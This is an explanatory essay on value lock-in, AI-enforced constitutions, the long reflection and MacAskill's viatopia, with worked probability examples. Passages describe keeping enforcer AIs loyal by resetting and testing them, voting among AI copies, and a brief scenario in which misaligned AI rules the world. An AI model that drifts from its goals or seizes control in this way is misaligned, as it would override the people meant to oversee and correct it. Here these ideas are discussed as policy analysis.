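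At the extreme, an institution could assign an AI guard to every person. In 2022, renting chips with at least roughly the computing power of a human brain cost about $10 an hour, or about $88,000 a year for a full-time guard. That is about 630 times the $140 per person at which Bostrom thought worldwide surveillance would be affordable. The price of computing has fallen between 6-fold and 300-fold per decade, and if that continued, the cost would reach $140 in 11 to 36 years.

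Finnveden and colleagues doubt the institution would need so much surveillance. It would mainly have to stop people from building weapons of mass destruction or a rival military power, and from leaving for parts of space it did not govern.

### What is feasible and what is likely

Finnveden and colleagues are confident that AI could store goals and prevent disruption. They are less confident that AI could be kept faithful to those goals, because nobody can list every way its goals might drift. They are especially confident that a civilisation could stay stable on Earth for millions of years, since it could do so without growing. Lasting trillions of years would require space travel, and there might be surprises in physics. Leaving aliens aside, they still think it more likely than not that a society could remain stable for a trillion years.

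These are judgements about what people could build, and they may not want to build it. Rival powers would have to agree, which is probably a greater obstacle than the cost. But if there is a constant chance each year of entering a permanent state, it will happen eventually. At 0.1% a year, the chance is 63% within 1,000 years and 99% within about 4,600.

People might also start making institutions more stable for modest reasons. If AI made wars and revolutions happen many times faster, people would want more stability just to live out their lives safely. They could then add to it gradually, without ever deciding to make anything permanent.

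### A tyranny or a constitution

MacAskill's *Persistent Path-Dependence*, published by Forethought, describes how a dominant power could make a constitution permanent. It would train an AGI to understand the constitution and want to enforce it, then build all police and military robots to obey. From time to time, it would reload the original AGI to check that later versions were still loyal. He compares this to raising the ghosts of James Madison and Alexander Hamilton to ask what the United States Constitution means.

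The method would work for almost any constitution. MacAskill imagines Stalin filling the government, police and army with copies of himself. Such a ruler might not need surveillance, because he could create subjects who sincerely approved of him. But people could use the same method to guarantee elections and free speech. Finnveden and colleagues point out that an institution can prevent revolutions and still let people change the system by voting. Some stability may be necessary to protect freedom, since a free society without it would have to keep defeating would-be tyrants forever.

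### Fixing only a few rules

A broad lock-in fixes most of a society's values, while a narrow one fixes a few rules and leaves the rest open. MacAskill's book *What We Owe the Future* describes a "lock-in paradox" in which people may have to lock in some institutions to prevent a more complete lock-in later. A world that permanently fixed only the three rules in the table would be an example of a narrow lock-in.

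| Rule | What could still change | What the enforcer would have to judge |
|---|---|---|
| No aggressive war | Governments, laws, trade and shares of wealth | Whether sabotage or blocking someone's sunlight is an attack |
| No weapons that could cause extinction | Nearly all research and industry | Which research leads to such weapons |
| A right of exit | Where people live, and under whose laws | Whether people can really leave, and what they may take |

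The ban on aggressive war would hardly limit growth, and might increase it by letting countries spend less on armies. The weapons ban would be harder to combine with new technology. Suppose researchers start a million projects a year, ten of which could lead to a weapon that might cause extinction. An enforcer that caught 99.9% of the dangerous projects and wrongly stopped 1% of the harmless ones would block about 10,000 harmless projects a year. If growth were proportional to the number of projects, it would fall only from 2% to 1.98%.

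But the enforcer would also miss a dangerous project about once a century. To miss only one every million years, it could overlook at most one dangerous project in ten million, and it would probably have to stop many more harmless ones. The rule would therefore allow growth, but how much depends on how well the enforcer could recognise dangerous research.

The right of exit conflicts with the need to stop people from leaving for ungoverned space, where they could build banned weapons. Settlers might be free to leave any government if an AI on each ship kept enforcing the three rules. They could then escape a bad ruler, but would still be bound by any flaws in the rules.

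Even an enforcer with only three rules would need enough power to impose many more. The economist Robin Hanson argues in *MacAskill on Value Lock-In* (2022) that a central power able to limit competition between values could itself cause the lock-in that MacAskill fears. Hanson expects values to converge much faster under such a power than under free competition.

A treaty might reduce this danger. MacAskill suggests that two countries, without a ruler over both, could each build their military and police AI to obey the treaty and let the other verify this. But a treaty covering the whole world would need every dangerous power to join.

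Other institutions could help keep values diverse. *On What we Owe the Future, Part 3* (2022), an essay on the blog Crooked Timber, criticizes MacAskill for treating technology as the cause of lock-in and ignoring institutions that prevent empire and let different cultures last without constant war. The right of exit could be one such institution, as long as people had somewhere different to go.

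### Whether the enforcer would stay reliable

As in 2022, nobody knows how to align advanced AI reliably. Finnveden and colleagues suspect that people could solve the problem with enough time and effort. They expect that if people fail, AI with the wrong goals will rule the world, so human politics will probably not continue as before.

Voting among copies of an AI helps only if the copies make different mistakes. If each of eleven copies has an independent 10% chance of judging a case wrongly, the majority will be wrong about 0.03% of the time. But if a flaw in their shared design makes them all wrong in 1% of cases, adding copies cannot bring the error rate below 1%.

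Hanson doubts that immortality makes values stable. Cities and nations can last indefinitely, yet their values change, and software "rots" even though computers can copy it perfectly. Finnveden and colleagues suggest that an institution could counter drift by repeatedly resetting its AI. But software often fails because everything around it has changed, which resetting does not fix. An institution that allowed growth would face this problem much more than a stagnant one.

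Resetting and testing AI systems might also be wrong in itself. Finnveden and colleagues acknowledge that some of their methods would raise severe ethical problems if applied to human minds, and that AI systems might matter morally too.

### Mistakes in the rules

Even a perfectly faithful AI would preserve its makers' mistakes. The three rules above, for example, ban weapons, but a laboratory could release a deadly pathogen by mistake without breaking any of them.

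Companies already write constitutions for AI, though not permanent ones. Anthropic published an 84-page constitution for its Claude models in January 2026. In *In Claude We Trust?*, Shany (2026) asks what the document's lack of explicit reference to human rights could mean for surveillance and armed conflict. According to an article in Lawfare, an American legal publication, phrases such as "overwhelming" evidence leave hard questions of interpretation. Making a constitution permanent would prevent companies from updating it regularly, an ability that another Lawfare article describes as an advantage of current constitutions.

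New technology can also make a clear rule ambiguous. "One person, one vote" is easy to apply today, but if digital people could copy themselves, whoever made the most copies could win elections. A stored mind could rule on the case, but it would first have to learn about a world its makers did not foresee. Finnveden and colleagues accept that it may be hard to distinguish a sensible response to new facts from a change in values.

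Meeting aliens would be an even greater surprise. Finnveden and colleagues cite models in which humanity probably won't see another civilisation for billions of years, while Hanson expects competition from one in roughly a billion years. In such a meeting, a ban on the most destructive weapons might leave humanity unable to deter an attack. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* suggests that AI could let a country commit itself irrevocably to retaliate, but the three rules might forbid the weapons needed to do so. If defending a star system against attack from another were easy enough, both civilisations could keep their territory and their rules.

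### The power to amend

Being able to amend the constitution would let people correct mistakes, but also remove its protections. Suppose each generation lasts 25 years and has a 1% chance of wanting to repeal the weapons ban. If one vote is enough, there is a 98% chance that some generation will repeal it within 10,000 years. If three generations in a row have to agree, the chance falls to about 0.04%.

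This delay would also affect good amendments. If each generation had a 50% chance of supporting an amendment, it would take 50 years on average to pass if it needed one vote, and 350 years if it needed three in a row. A civilisation could wait that long to remove an outdated voting rule, but perhaps not to ban a newly discovered weapon. It could let people add temporary bans quickly and require the long procedure only for repeals.

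These figures depend on each generation making up its own mind. MacAskill points out that future people may be able to choose the values of their children and of the AI systems they create. If so, one generation could make sure that the next two voted as it wished. Long lives could have a similar effect, because the same people might vote each time. The right to amend the constitution would then be safe only if another rule stopped people from choosing the values of future voters.

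The amendment procedure raises the same problem. If a simple majority can change it, a majority that wants to repeal the weapons ban can first make repeal easy. If nobody can change it, any mistake in it is permanent. The procedure could apply to itself, so that three generations would have to agree to weaken it. But people would then be slow to correct the procedure if it proved too strict.

### Lasting effects without perfect stability

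MacAskill thinks today's choices can have lasting effects even if no institution stays perfectly stable. He looks for effects that could easily have gone another way, would last for much of civilisation's lifetime and would predictably make the future better or worse. For example, if the United States or China came to dominate the world, which one won could make the future better or worse on average, even if its government later changed beyond recognition.

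People might also turn short-term power into lasting power, which MacAskill calls reaching "lock-in escape velocity". A government that is secure for 10 years could use that time to secure the next 20, and then the next 40. If it had a 10% chance of losing power in each period, it would have about a 17% chance of lasting through 17 periods, or 1.3 million years. If its chance of losing power also halved with each period, it would have an 81% chance of lasting forever.

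MacAskill cites the American founders as an example of lasting influence. Their constitution has preserved some of their values for more than two centuries, and those values could last far longer if the United States built the first superintelligence and based AI-enforced institutions on them. People might also modify their own minds so that they could never doubt a religion or party, and then live and hold power indefinitely.

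MacAskill estimates that events this century will remove about a third of the expected variance in the future's value, a measure of how widely the possible futures differ. He attributes most of that reduction to causes other than human extinction or an AI takeover. The estimate is a personal judgement, and it assumes that AGI will probably arrive within a few decades.

### Whether present influence washes out

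In *The Case for Strong Longtermism* (2021), Greaves and MacAskill argue that people can affect the very distant future by influencing which "persistent state" the world enters, meaning a condition in which it is likely to remain for an extremely long time. Human extinction is one such state, and they think rule by an immortal AI could be another. For some other decisions, they accept the "washing-out hypothesis", which holds that the effects of what people do now will fade or become unpredictable.

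In *The scope of longtermism*, Thorstad argues that most actions have no large and lasting effect, and that for most actions the probability of an effect falls quickly as its size increases. If an action's long-term effects followed a bell curve centred on zero with a standard deviation of ten lives saved, the chance of saving more than fifty would be below one in a million. Thorstad accepts that there may be exceptions, such as a $70 million American programme that tracked about 95% of the near-Earth asteroids more than a kilometre wide.

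Schwitzgebel argues in *The Washout Argument Against Longtermism* that nothing we can do now will have more than a negligible expected benefit a billion years from now. Even if the chance of losing good values were only 1% per million years, they would have about a 0.004% chance of lasting a billion years.

That calculation assumes a constant risk. If the risk halved every million years, the values would have a 98% chance of lasting forever. So the disagreement is partly about whether AI can keep reducing the risk of change. Schwitzgebel doubts it, because a rigid system might fail to cope with unforeseen problems and creative people would be hard to constrain. Allowing amendments would make the system less rigid, but it would also let later generations undo what their ancestors had made permanent.

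Schwitzgebel also argues that nobody can tell which present actions would make the distant future better. On this view, we cannot even justify the claim that a nuclear war would probably do more harm than good over a billion years. Making an institution permanent does not answer this objection, because a permanent institution could turn out to be harmful.

MacAskill replies to people who apply this doubt to everything except extinction. If humans died out but most other mammals survived, he thinks another species would probably rebuild civilisation. Even if all life on Earth ended, he puts the chance that aliens would eventually settle our part of the universe at around 50%. Together, these estimates leave at most about a 25% chance that this region would stay empty. The value of preventing human extinction therefore depends largely on who would replace us, and anyone who considers it very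 important is already predicting which civilisation would be better.

This is a good reply to someone who worries only about extinction, but Schwitzgebel rejects that prediction as well. The washing-out hypothesis is probably right about most everyday decisions. Greaves and Tarsney (2023) observe in *Minimal and Expansive Longtermism* that the standard case for prioritizing the far future covers only a small set of risks and choices. Writing the first constitution for an AI with the power to enforce it could plausibly be added to that set.

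## A safe waiting stage before irreversible choices

People who doubt that anyone today can write good permanent rules could instead make the world safe, put off irreversible choices, and wait until they understand more to decide what the long future should be like.

### The long reflection

Ord's strategy for humanity has three phases: reach existential security, reflect, then achieve humanity's potential. He calls the middle phase the Long Reflection.

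The case for a waiting stage starts from past moral mistakes. In interviews collected in *Quotes about the long reflection* (MichaelA, 2020), MacAskill observes that Aristotle thought hard about ethics and still defended slavery. People today are probably making mistakes just as bad. *For A Deep Reflection*, an online essay, adds that people settling space a few centuries ago might have taken slavery with them, and that people settling it today might take factory farming.

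Even careful theories can disagree about whether a population's existence is good or bad. Suppose a trillion people each have a welfare of 1. The population's value is plus one trillion under a theory that adds up everyone's welfare, but minus one trillion under a theory that first subtracts a threshold of 2 from each person's welfare. A civilisation that filled the galaxy while following the wrong theory might make things worse with every new settlement.

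Proposed lengths for the reflection vary widely. The reference entry *Long reflection* quotes Ord's "centuries (or more)" and a 2018 remark by MacAskill that it might take a million years. In another interview, MacAskill imagined ten billion people debating for 10,000 years, which he compared to a person thinking for a while before choosing a career.

MacAskill thought humanity should first reduce extinction risk almost to zero and perhaps end poverty. By then, people would have much better technology and far greater intelligence. AI could develop moral arguments and even create new experiences that taught people about value, but people would make the judgements, at least at first. He thought it would be reckless to tell an AI to work out what is right and then do it.

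If the debate doesn't end in agreement, people could divide the universe and trade. With ten trillion galaxies and ten billion people, each person would get a thousand galaxies. MacAskill expected this to turn out fairly well, but he worried that many owners might miss the right answer, if there is one, so he would prefer them to reflect first.

People disagree about what would have to wait. In a narrow version, humanity puts off only a few steps, above all settling other star systems. *Is Optimal Reflection Competitive with Extinction Risk Reduction?* (Jordan Arel, 2025) describes a broader version, in which humanity slows or defers high-stakes technological and social changes in general. According to *For A Deep Reflection*, Ord has said that he never meant a precise plan, and freezing progress for 1,000 years isn't tenable.

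### What waiting would cost

If humanity has a billion years ahead and every year is equally valuable, waiting 10,000 years loses 0.001% of the future's value. As in Bostrom's argument about astronomical waste, the lost time matters very little, and much less than any extra danger.

The table assumes that waiting adds a hazard of one in a million per year. This includes only dangers that people would escape by moving on, since a threat that would also reach settlers at other stars is no reason to hurry. The last two columns show the fastest average growth in energy use that people could sustain throughout the wait. By the earlier figures, energy use could grow to about 10,000 times today's level before reaching the limit of Earth's sunlight, and to about a hundred trillion times before reaching that of the Sun's whole output.

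| Length of wait | Share of a billion years lost | Added chance of catastrophe | Yearly growth in energy use, Earth's sunlight only | Yearly growth, whole Sun |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 years | 0.00001% | 0.01% | 9.6% | 38% |
| 1,000 years | 0.0001% | 0.1% | 0.9% | 3.3% |
| 10,000 years | 0.001% | 1% | 0.09% | 0.3% |
| 1 million years | 0.1% | 63% | 0.0009% | 0.003% |

Waiting a century would hardly restrict growth, even if people stayed on Earth. If the wait lasted 10,000 years, energy use could barely grow each year on average, though people might reach the limit early and then live with vastly more energy than we have. Expanding to other stars would not restore today's growth rates for long either, because resources would grow at most with the cube of time.

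Ord, quoted in *What is existential security?* (MichaelA, 2020), says that humanity should set a strict "risk budget" for its entire future and spend it with great care. If the budget allowed a 10% chance of catastrophe over all time, the 10,000-year wait in the table would use up about a tenth of it.

Whether that is a good use of the budget depends on how much reflection improves the future. If it raised the future from 10% to 20% of the best feasible value, people should accept up to a 50% chance of catastrophe to get it, but only about a 1% chance if it raised the future from 90% to 91%. Someone who expects surviving futures to be nearly as good as possible even without that reflection therefore has little reason to wait.

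Under the broad version, a society that stopped developing technology in order to think would also keep its existing dangers for the whole period, as Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model implies. It would need to reach a very low hazard before stopping, or keep improving its defences while holding back other inventions.

A long wait may also be unfair to the people who live through it. In *Reflecting on the Long Reflection*, Felix Stocker asks how anyone could expect 500 generations to sacrifice their own interests for people further from them in time than we are from the builders of the pyramids. A ban on leaving for other stars would barely affect most of those generations. But if the wait also delayed treatments for ageing, as Stocker expects it might, billions of people would die because of the delay.

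### Viatopia

In January 2026, MacAskill proposed a more general target, viatopia, partly because he no longer thought the waiting stage had to be long. Forethought's *Viatopia* (2026) defines it as a society that has not reached one of the best possible futures but is on course for one, even if nobody yet knows what that future would be like. The name means "by way of this place". The long reflection is one possible viatopia. Another is the philosopher Robert Nozick's "meta-utopia", in which communities pursue different ideals, anyone may leave, and no community can impose its ideal on the rest.

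*What sort of post-superintelligence society should we aim for?* (MacAskill, 2026), a version of the essay with fuller notes, gives an exact definition of a viatopia as a society whose expected value is at least half that of a guaranteed best feasible outcome. Suppose a near-best future is worth 90% of the best feasible one and every other future is worth nothing. A society would then need at least a 56% chance of reaching a near-best future to count as a viatopia. If the other futures were as bad as the best one is good, it would need at least a 79% chance.

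This standard is very different from safety. In MacAskill's earlier example, removing all risk to survival would raise the world's expected value to only 10% of the maximum, far short of 50%. A society could also, in principle, meet the standard while facing a large risk of extinction, as long as its prospects were excellent if it survived.

MacAskill contrasts viatopia with two other approaches. Utopians choose an ideal society and aim for it, but the ideal societies of the past look terrible to later generations. The philosopher Karl Popper preferred "piecemeal engineering", solving the most urgent problems one at a time. The writer Kevin Kelly calls a similar approach "protopianism". MacAskill thinks this approach is not enough when many huge problems arrive together. For example, it does not help people decide whether to speed up AI to cure diseases or slow it down to gain wisdom and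 security.

MacAskill describes what a viatopia would contain by adapting an idea from the philosopher John Rawls, who used the term "primary goods" for things that rational people want whatever else they want, such as health and freedom of thought. MacAskill's "societal primary goods" would help a society whatever future its people were aiming for. He suggests material abundance, scientific knowledge and technology, the ability to avoid war and other destructive competition, the ability to gain from trade, and very low catastrophic risk. Viatopia therefore requires a lot of growth, unlike the broad version of the long reflection.

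A rich and safe society could still choose badly, so MacAskill adds conditions for steering. People should keep a wide variety of futures possible, and be able and willing to reflect on their values. Better arguments should win over time, and decisions should help people achieve what they value. All this has to be stable enough that nobody can easily overturn it. In an interview summarised in *Will MacAskill on why AI character matters even more than you think* (Wiblin, 2026), he compares the aim to America's Constitutional Convention, which fixed a way of making decisions and left room for experiment.

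### Whether viatopia gives enough guidance

In the 80,000 Hours transcript, interviewer Rob Wiblin asked whether the idea was vacuous, since it amounts to saying that a good future requires first reaching a point from which one is likely. MacAskill replied that he intended it as a framework for organising people's thinking, but not a completely trivial one.

Simon, a reader of the essay, asked when someone aiming for viatopia would act differently from a piecemeal reformer, since reformers also want abundance and safety. They would differ when a quick gain closes off later choices. For example, letting the first company to arrive in space keep whatever it can mine might make everyone richer within a decade, but also settle who owns the solar system. A reformer who looked only at urgent problems might accept this, while someone aiming for viatopia would at least want the claims to be temporary.

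David Mathers, another reader, saw no reason to think that people would describe a viatopia any better than they have described utopias. MacAskill answers that lost travellers can know they should climb to higher ground without knowing their destination. This analogy works well for the primary goods, since almost any goal is easier to reach with knowledge and without war, but less well for the steering conditions. Wei Dai pointed out that people disagree strongly about which arguments are better, so they can't easily design a process in which the better ones win. Dai thinks designing one would take a breakthrough in understanding how to do philosophy that convinced everyone. Dai also suspects that people adopt moral views partly to gain status, and that they avoid admitting this.

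Simon thought ordinary institutions might be enough. Governments would prevent monopolies, tax people for the harm they do to others, and let markets find the best future. Ord objected that even perfect markets guarantee only that nobody can gain without someone else losing. That could be true of a world where one person has everything and eight billion live in misery. Governments could reach a better outcome by first redistributing wealth, but then the improvement would come mostly from redistribution rather than from markets. Simon agreed that redistribution was essential.

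Charbel Raphael doubts that any single approach is enough and would combine them. Small and medium-sized societies would try out different ideals, and a fixed budget would go to the most urgent problems. Viatopia would be a shared aim that motivates people without dictating where they end up. Raphael considers the shared aim the hardest part, because shared values usually come from history rather than design.

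*Viatopia* was to be the first essay in a series about what to aim for. Forethought's *William MacAskill* page lists separate articles he wrote over the next few months on several parts of the problem, including world government and an international convention on AI.

One of these parts is how people would pay for whatever they agreed was good. Suppose a million people each value a dollar spent on some shared ideal at a hundred-thousandth of a dollar spent on themselves. None of them would give alone. But if everyone gives a dollar, a million dollars goes to the ideal, which is worth ten dollars to each person, so they would all vote for a tax to pay for it.

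Without a tax, each would do better to let the others pay. MacAskill doubts that advanced AI would solve this problem. People who expected to negotiate might alter their own minds to stop caring about the ideal, so that nobody could persuade them to contribute. He thinks this is a reason to have a "leviathan" that can make binding rules. A civilisation might therefore need an enforcer after the reflection as well as during it.

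### Hanson's objection

In *‘Long reflection’ is crazy bad idea* (2021), Hanson attacks the broad version. In excerpts quoted in Stefan Schubert's *Robin Hanson on the Long Reflection* (2021), he argues that irreversible change is ordinary. Many small choices point the same way, and within a few decades they add up to something that people could undo only with enormous difficulty. Preventing every irreversible change for centuries would mean controlling what billions of people do every day, whereas preventing a nuclear war means stopping a few exceptional acts. Any body with that much control could fairly be called a world government.

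Hanson also fears that the stage would never end. People would grow up in a static world of debate and come to think it ideal. If ending it required a strong consensus, a small group could keep it going forever.

The length of the waiting stage depends heavily on the voting rule for ending it. Suppose ten blocs vote once in each generation of 25 years, and each has an independent 50% chance of voting to end the stage. If all ten must agree, the stage will last about 25,600 years on average. If seven are enough, it will last about 145 years. But if each generation liked the arrangement more than the last, those chances would fall, and even the seven-bloc rule might never end the stage.

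A fixed end date would make the waiting stage less likely to become permanent, because people would have to agree to continue it, not to stop it. But it would also let an impatient minority end the stage before anyone had learned much. No voting rule removes both dangers, so people would have to decide which mistake was worse. Ending too early might lead to a badly planned expansion, while never ending would be a permanent plateau.

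Some replies to Hanson under Schubert's post defend a narrower wait. One commenter would allow many changes that are very hard to reverse, as long as a core of truth-seeking guided civilisation's direction and people forbade only what they could never undo. Hanson answered that irreversibility is a matter of cost, and that people could reverse anything short of extinction if they accepted a high enough cost. He is right that there is no sharp line, but a law does not need one, because it could ban a few listed steps, such as sending self-copying probes to other stars, and allow everything else.

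Another commenter thought that a moratorium on the most powerful AI could last for decades while people went on ending poverty and curing diseases, though more slowly. A sceptic replied that governments could hardly pay for research on Alzheimer's disease and then forbid anything that let people live past 120. In the sceptic's view, technologies that benefit their users immediately would be the hardest to hold back. Interstellar travel would be easier to delay, because few people would gain much from reaching another star within their lifetime.

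Part of the disagreement is about values. In his book *The Age of Em*, Hanson describes a future economy in which emulated human brains compete intensely for work. In the discussion, he said he would prefer even an unconstrained version of that future to an eternal reflection. Several readers would not, so they would accept a greater risk of stagnation to prevent that future.

### Security against open options

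Reaching safety may require irreversible choices. Stocker's main example is nuclear war. Ending that danger might take a world government or one dominant power, but whether to have either is the kind of question the reflection is meant to settle. The same applies if people need to enhance their minds to think well enough, or to extend their lives so that they care how the debate ends. Participants would then have made many of the decisions before the reflection began.

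People would also have to restrict some options to protect the rest. If anyone is free to build a weapon that could kill everybody, every other future is at risk. The founders of a waiting stage therefore have to judge which options are worth keeping open. They could prefer measures that expire or that a later vote could reverse. An inspection treaty that lapses after 30 years closes off much less than a world army does, but it may provide less security.

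The idea is still coherent as long as safety and openness are matters of degree. Suppose a treaty would bring existential risk down to 2% and leave 95% of the good futures open, while a world government would bring it down to 1% and leave 70% open. The treaty is clearly better if those futures are equally valuable. The three phases of Ord's strategy would then overlap, because people would have to do some of their reflecting before they were safe.

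In an article included in MichaelA's *Quotes about the long reflection*, Lukas Gloor criticises the related argument that we should simply prevent extinction and let wiser descendants decide everything else, including whether spreading into space would create too much suffering. Suppose that careful, compassionate people end up in control in only 30% of the futures where humanity survives. They would stop expansion if they found that it would do more harm than good, but in the other 70%, nobody would have considered the question. The option to stop is therefore available mainly where it is least needed. Gloor thinks it still has some value, since careful people may discover things that we have missed.

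Gloor's argument supports the steering conditions more than it counts against waiting. Survival gives people time, but somebody also has to make it likely that those in power will use it to think.

### Whether AI would make the wait short

A short wait would avoid many of these problems. If ten powers each have a 1% chance per century of breaking the agreement, it has a 99% chance of lasting ten years, 90% for a century and 37% for a thousand years. Its chance of lasting 10,000 years is about one in 23,000.

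MacAskill now expects that the reflection need not last long, because superintelligence could do so much thinking. *For A Deep Reflection* suggests that AI might help people make more progress in a few years than they could otherwise make in a thousand. As an extreme case, Stocker considers a computer the size of a planet, which could perform 10^42 computations per second. All the humans who have ever lived have performed roughly 10^36 mental computations, so the computer could in principle repeat all human thought a million times every second.

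But Stocker doubts that moral philosophy is mostly computation. He suspects that thinkers' best ideas, as well as their worst mistakes, come from responding to the problems of their own time. He also doubts that there is a single answer. He borrows the philosopher Isaiah Berlin's argument that some good ways of life, such as those of Athens and Sparta, cannot be combined. More computing power would not remove such a conflict, though it might help people see that they needed a compromise.

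A reader of *For A Deep Reflection* similarly argues that people who reason for a long time without testing their ideas can go badly wrong, because each step may contain an error. If each step has a 1% chance of error, a chain of 100 steps has only a 37% chance of being sound. The reader would let people reflect while they expand to other stars, so that they could learn from how different societies turned out. But a failed experiment at another star might be impossible to stop. People could run many of the same experiments on Earth, where others can observe the results and step in.

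AI also cannot change people's minds as fast as it can compute. Even if it found an excellent argument in an afternoon, billions of people would need time to understand it and some reason to trust it. This suggests a wait of decades, much longer than the computation would take but much shorter than 10,000 years.

A more radical view is that people can ignore all these questions until they have aligned superintelligence, and then ask it. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* compares starting early to looking for new drugs just before AI takes over drug discovery. This argument is a good reason not to spend this decade trying to settle ethics. But an aligned AI may serve whoever controls it, and that person might not ask. People will also have to choose who controls it, and whether anyone can make permanent claims in the meantime, before it can answer.

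### Who takes part

Mathers noticed that the viatopia essay does not mention concentrated power or wealth. MacAskill addressed this the following month, when he told Wiblin that many people who worry about existential risk want very few actors, perhaps only one, to guide humanity through the danger. He disagrees, because any single actor probably has the wrong moral views and may not improve them. People who rise to supreme power have often been cruel, and hardly anyone dares to tell them they are wrong.

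*The Long (Self-)Correction*, an online essay, gives another reason to include many people. It attributes moral progress largely to ideas spreading through a network of people who have different blind spots and point out one another's errors. A few hundred clever people in one building would probably share too many blind spots.

Wide participation does not guarantee progress, however. On the Dwarkesh Podcast, Dwarkesh Patel asked whether a long reflection might be dangerous, because if abolition and democracy were lucky accidents, a thousand more years of change might undo them. MacAskill replied that moral progress isn't generally random, since many forces act on what people believe. But those forces would have to keep working during the wait. Some past reforms owed much to people who could leave, protest or set up a rival society, and a government that enforced the wait too broadly might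 prevent all three.

MacAskill also asks whether AI systems and future generations should have power. If AI systems matter morally, leaving them out could repeat Aristotle's mistake. If they get votes, they could multiply those votes by copying themselves. The founders would have to settle this question before the reflection began, because they would need to know who was taking part.

### Who would keep others waiting

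Even if everybody gained from an agreement to wait, each power might gain more by breaking it. Suppose a power expects a tenth of the universe if all sides wait, everything if it leaves early and succeeds, and nothing if it fails or somebody else leaves first. If it is sure the others will wait, it does better by leaving early whenever its chance of success is above 10%. If it thinks there is only a 50% chance that they will wait, that threshold falls to 5%. Distrust therefore makes the agreement harder to enforce. Stocker concludes that everyone would expect the agreement to collapse, but that follows only if the others cannot make an early leaver's success unlikely enough.

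A power that expected to learn something important during the waiting stage would lose more by leaving early. Those most certain of their values would have the least reason to wait, but their plans might do the most harm if left uncorrected.

Growth during a pause makes the pause harder to enforce. This is partly why MacAskill opposes pausing AI training now. Companies could keep building computers during the pause, so anyone who broke it could advance much faster than before. Less careful developers would also have caught up. He would prefer to slow down when AI begins to automate AI research, because people could then study the systems that came just before the dangerous ones. He suggests holding an international convention at that point to decide what happens next.

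The same problem would arise in space. If sending small craft to every star system in the galaxy took one hour of the Sun's output, which is within Forethought's estimate, a group that controlled a thousandth of that output could collect enough energy in about six weeks. The richer the solar system became, the more people would have the means to end the wait. Inspectors might therefore have to limit who could collect large amounts of solar energy, while allowing the economy as a whole to grow.

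Somebody has to do the inspecting. The table shows what each arrangement of power would mean for a waiting stage.

| Who or what holds the stage in place | What could wait | Growth meanwhile | Most likely failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| World government | Almost anything | As much as the rulers allow | The rulers never end the stage |
| One leading state | Settlement and rival AI projects, while its lead lasts | Fast at home, restricted for rivals | The state decides for everyone |
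| Coalition of states | The same, if the members control the key technology | Fast for members | Members fall out, or exclude everyone else |
| Treaty between rivals | A few steps that inspectors can detect | Nearly all | One side breaks it |
| Strong defence with no enforcer | Only what each group chooses to put off | Nearly all | Somebody leaves first |
| AI bound to fixed rules | Whatever the rules list | Everything the rules leave alone | The rules contain a mistake, perhaps about when to stop |

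A single country might be able to stop space settlement sooner than people expect. Notes to a 2026 Forethought podcast suggest that SpaceX's Starship rocket could give the United States around 99% of the world's launch capacity. The United States could use this to make everyone wait, or to shut out its rivals while its own companies went ahead.

MacAskill prefers a coalition of democracies to a project run by the United States alone. If each of five democracies had an independent 20% chance of becoming authoritarian, there would be about a 0.03% chance that all five did and a 67% chance that at least one did. The coalition would therefore need rules that a single bad member could not exploit. The chances may not be independent, since the same AI could help would-be dictators in every country. MacAskill admits a "huge tension" between such a project and his wish to spread power widely, because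 the project would have to restrain its competitors.

A treaty that restricted only a few actions would concentrate power the least. It could forbid probes to other stars and permanent claims to the Sun's energy for, say, 50 years, with inspectors from several rival powers at every large launch site and solar collector. People could go on inventing, trading and getting richer. But the treaty would do nothing about a dangerous technology it didn't list, and it would be unlikely to survive if one power pulled far ahead. A stronger authority could deal with both problems, but it would have to be willing to give up its power after the 50 years.
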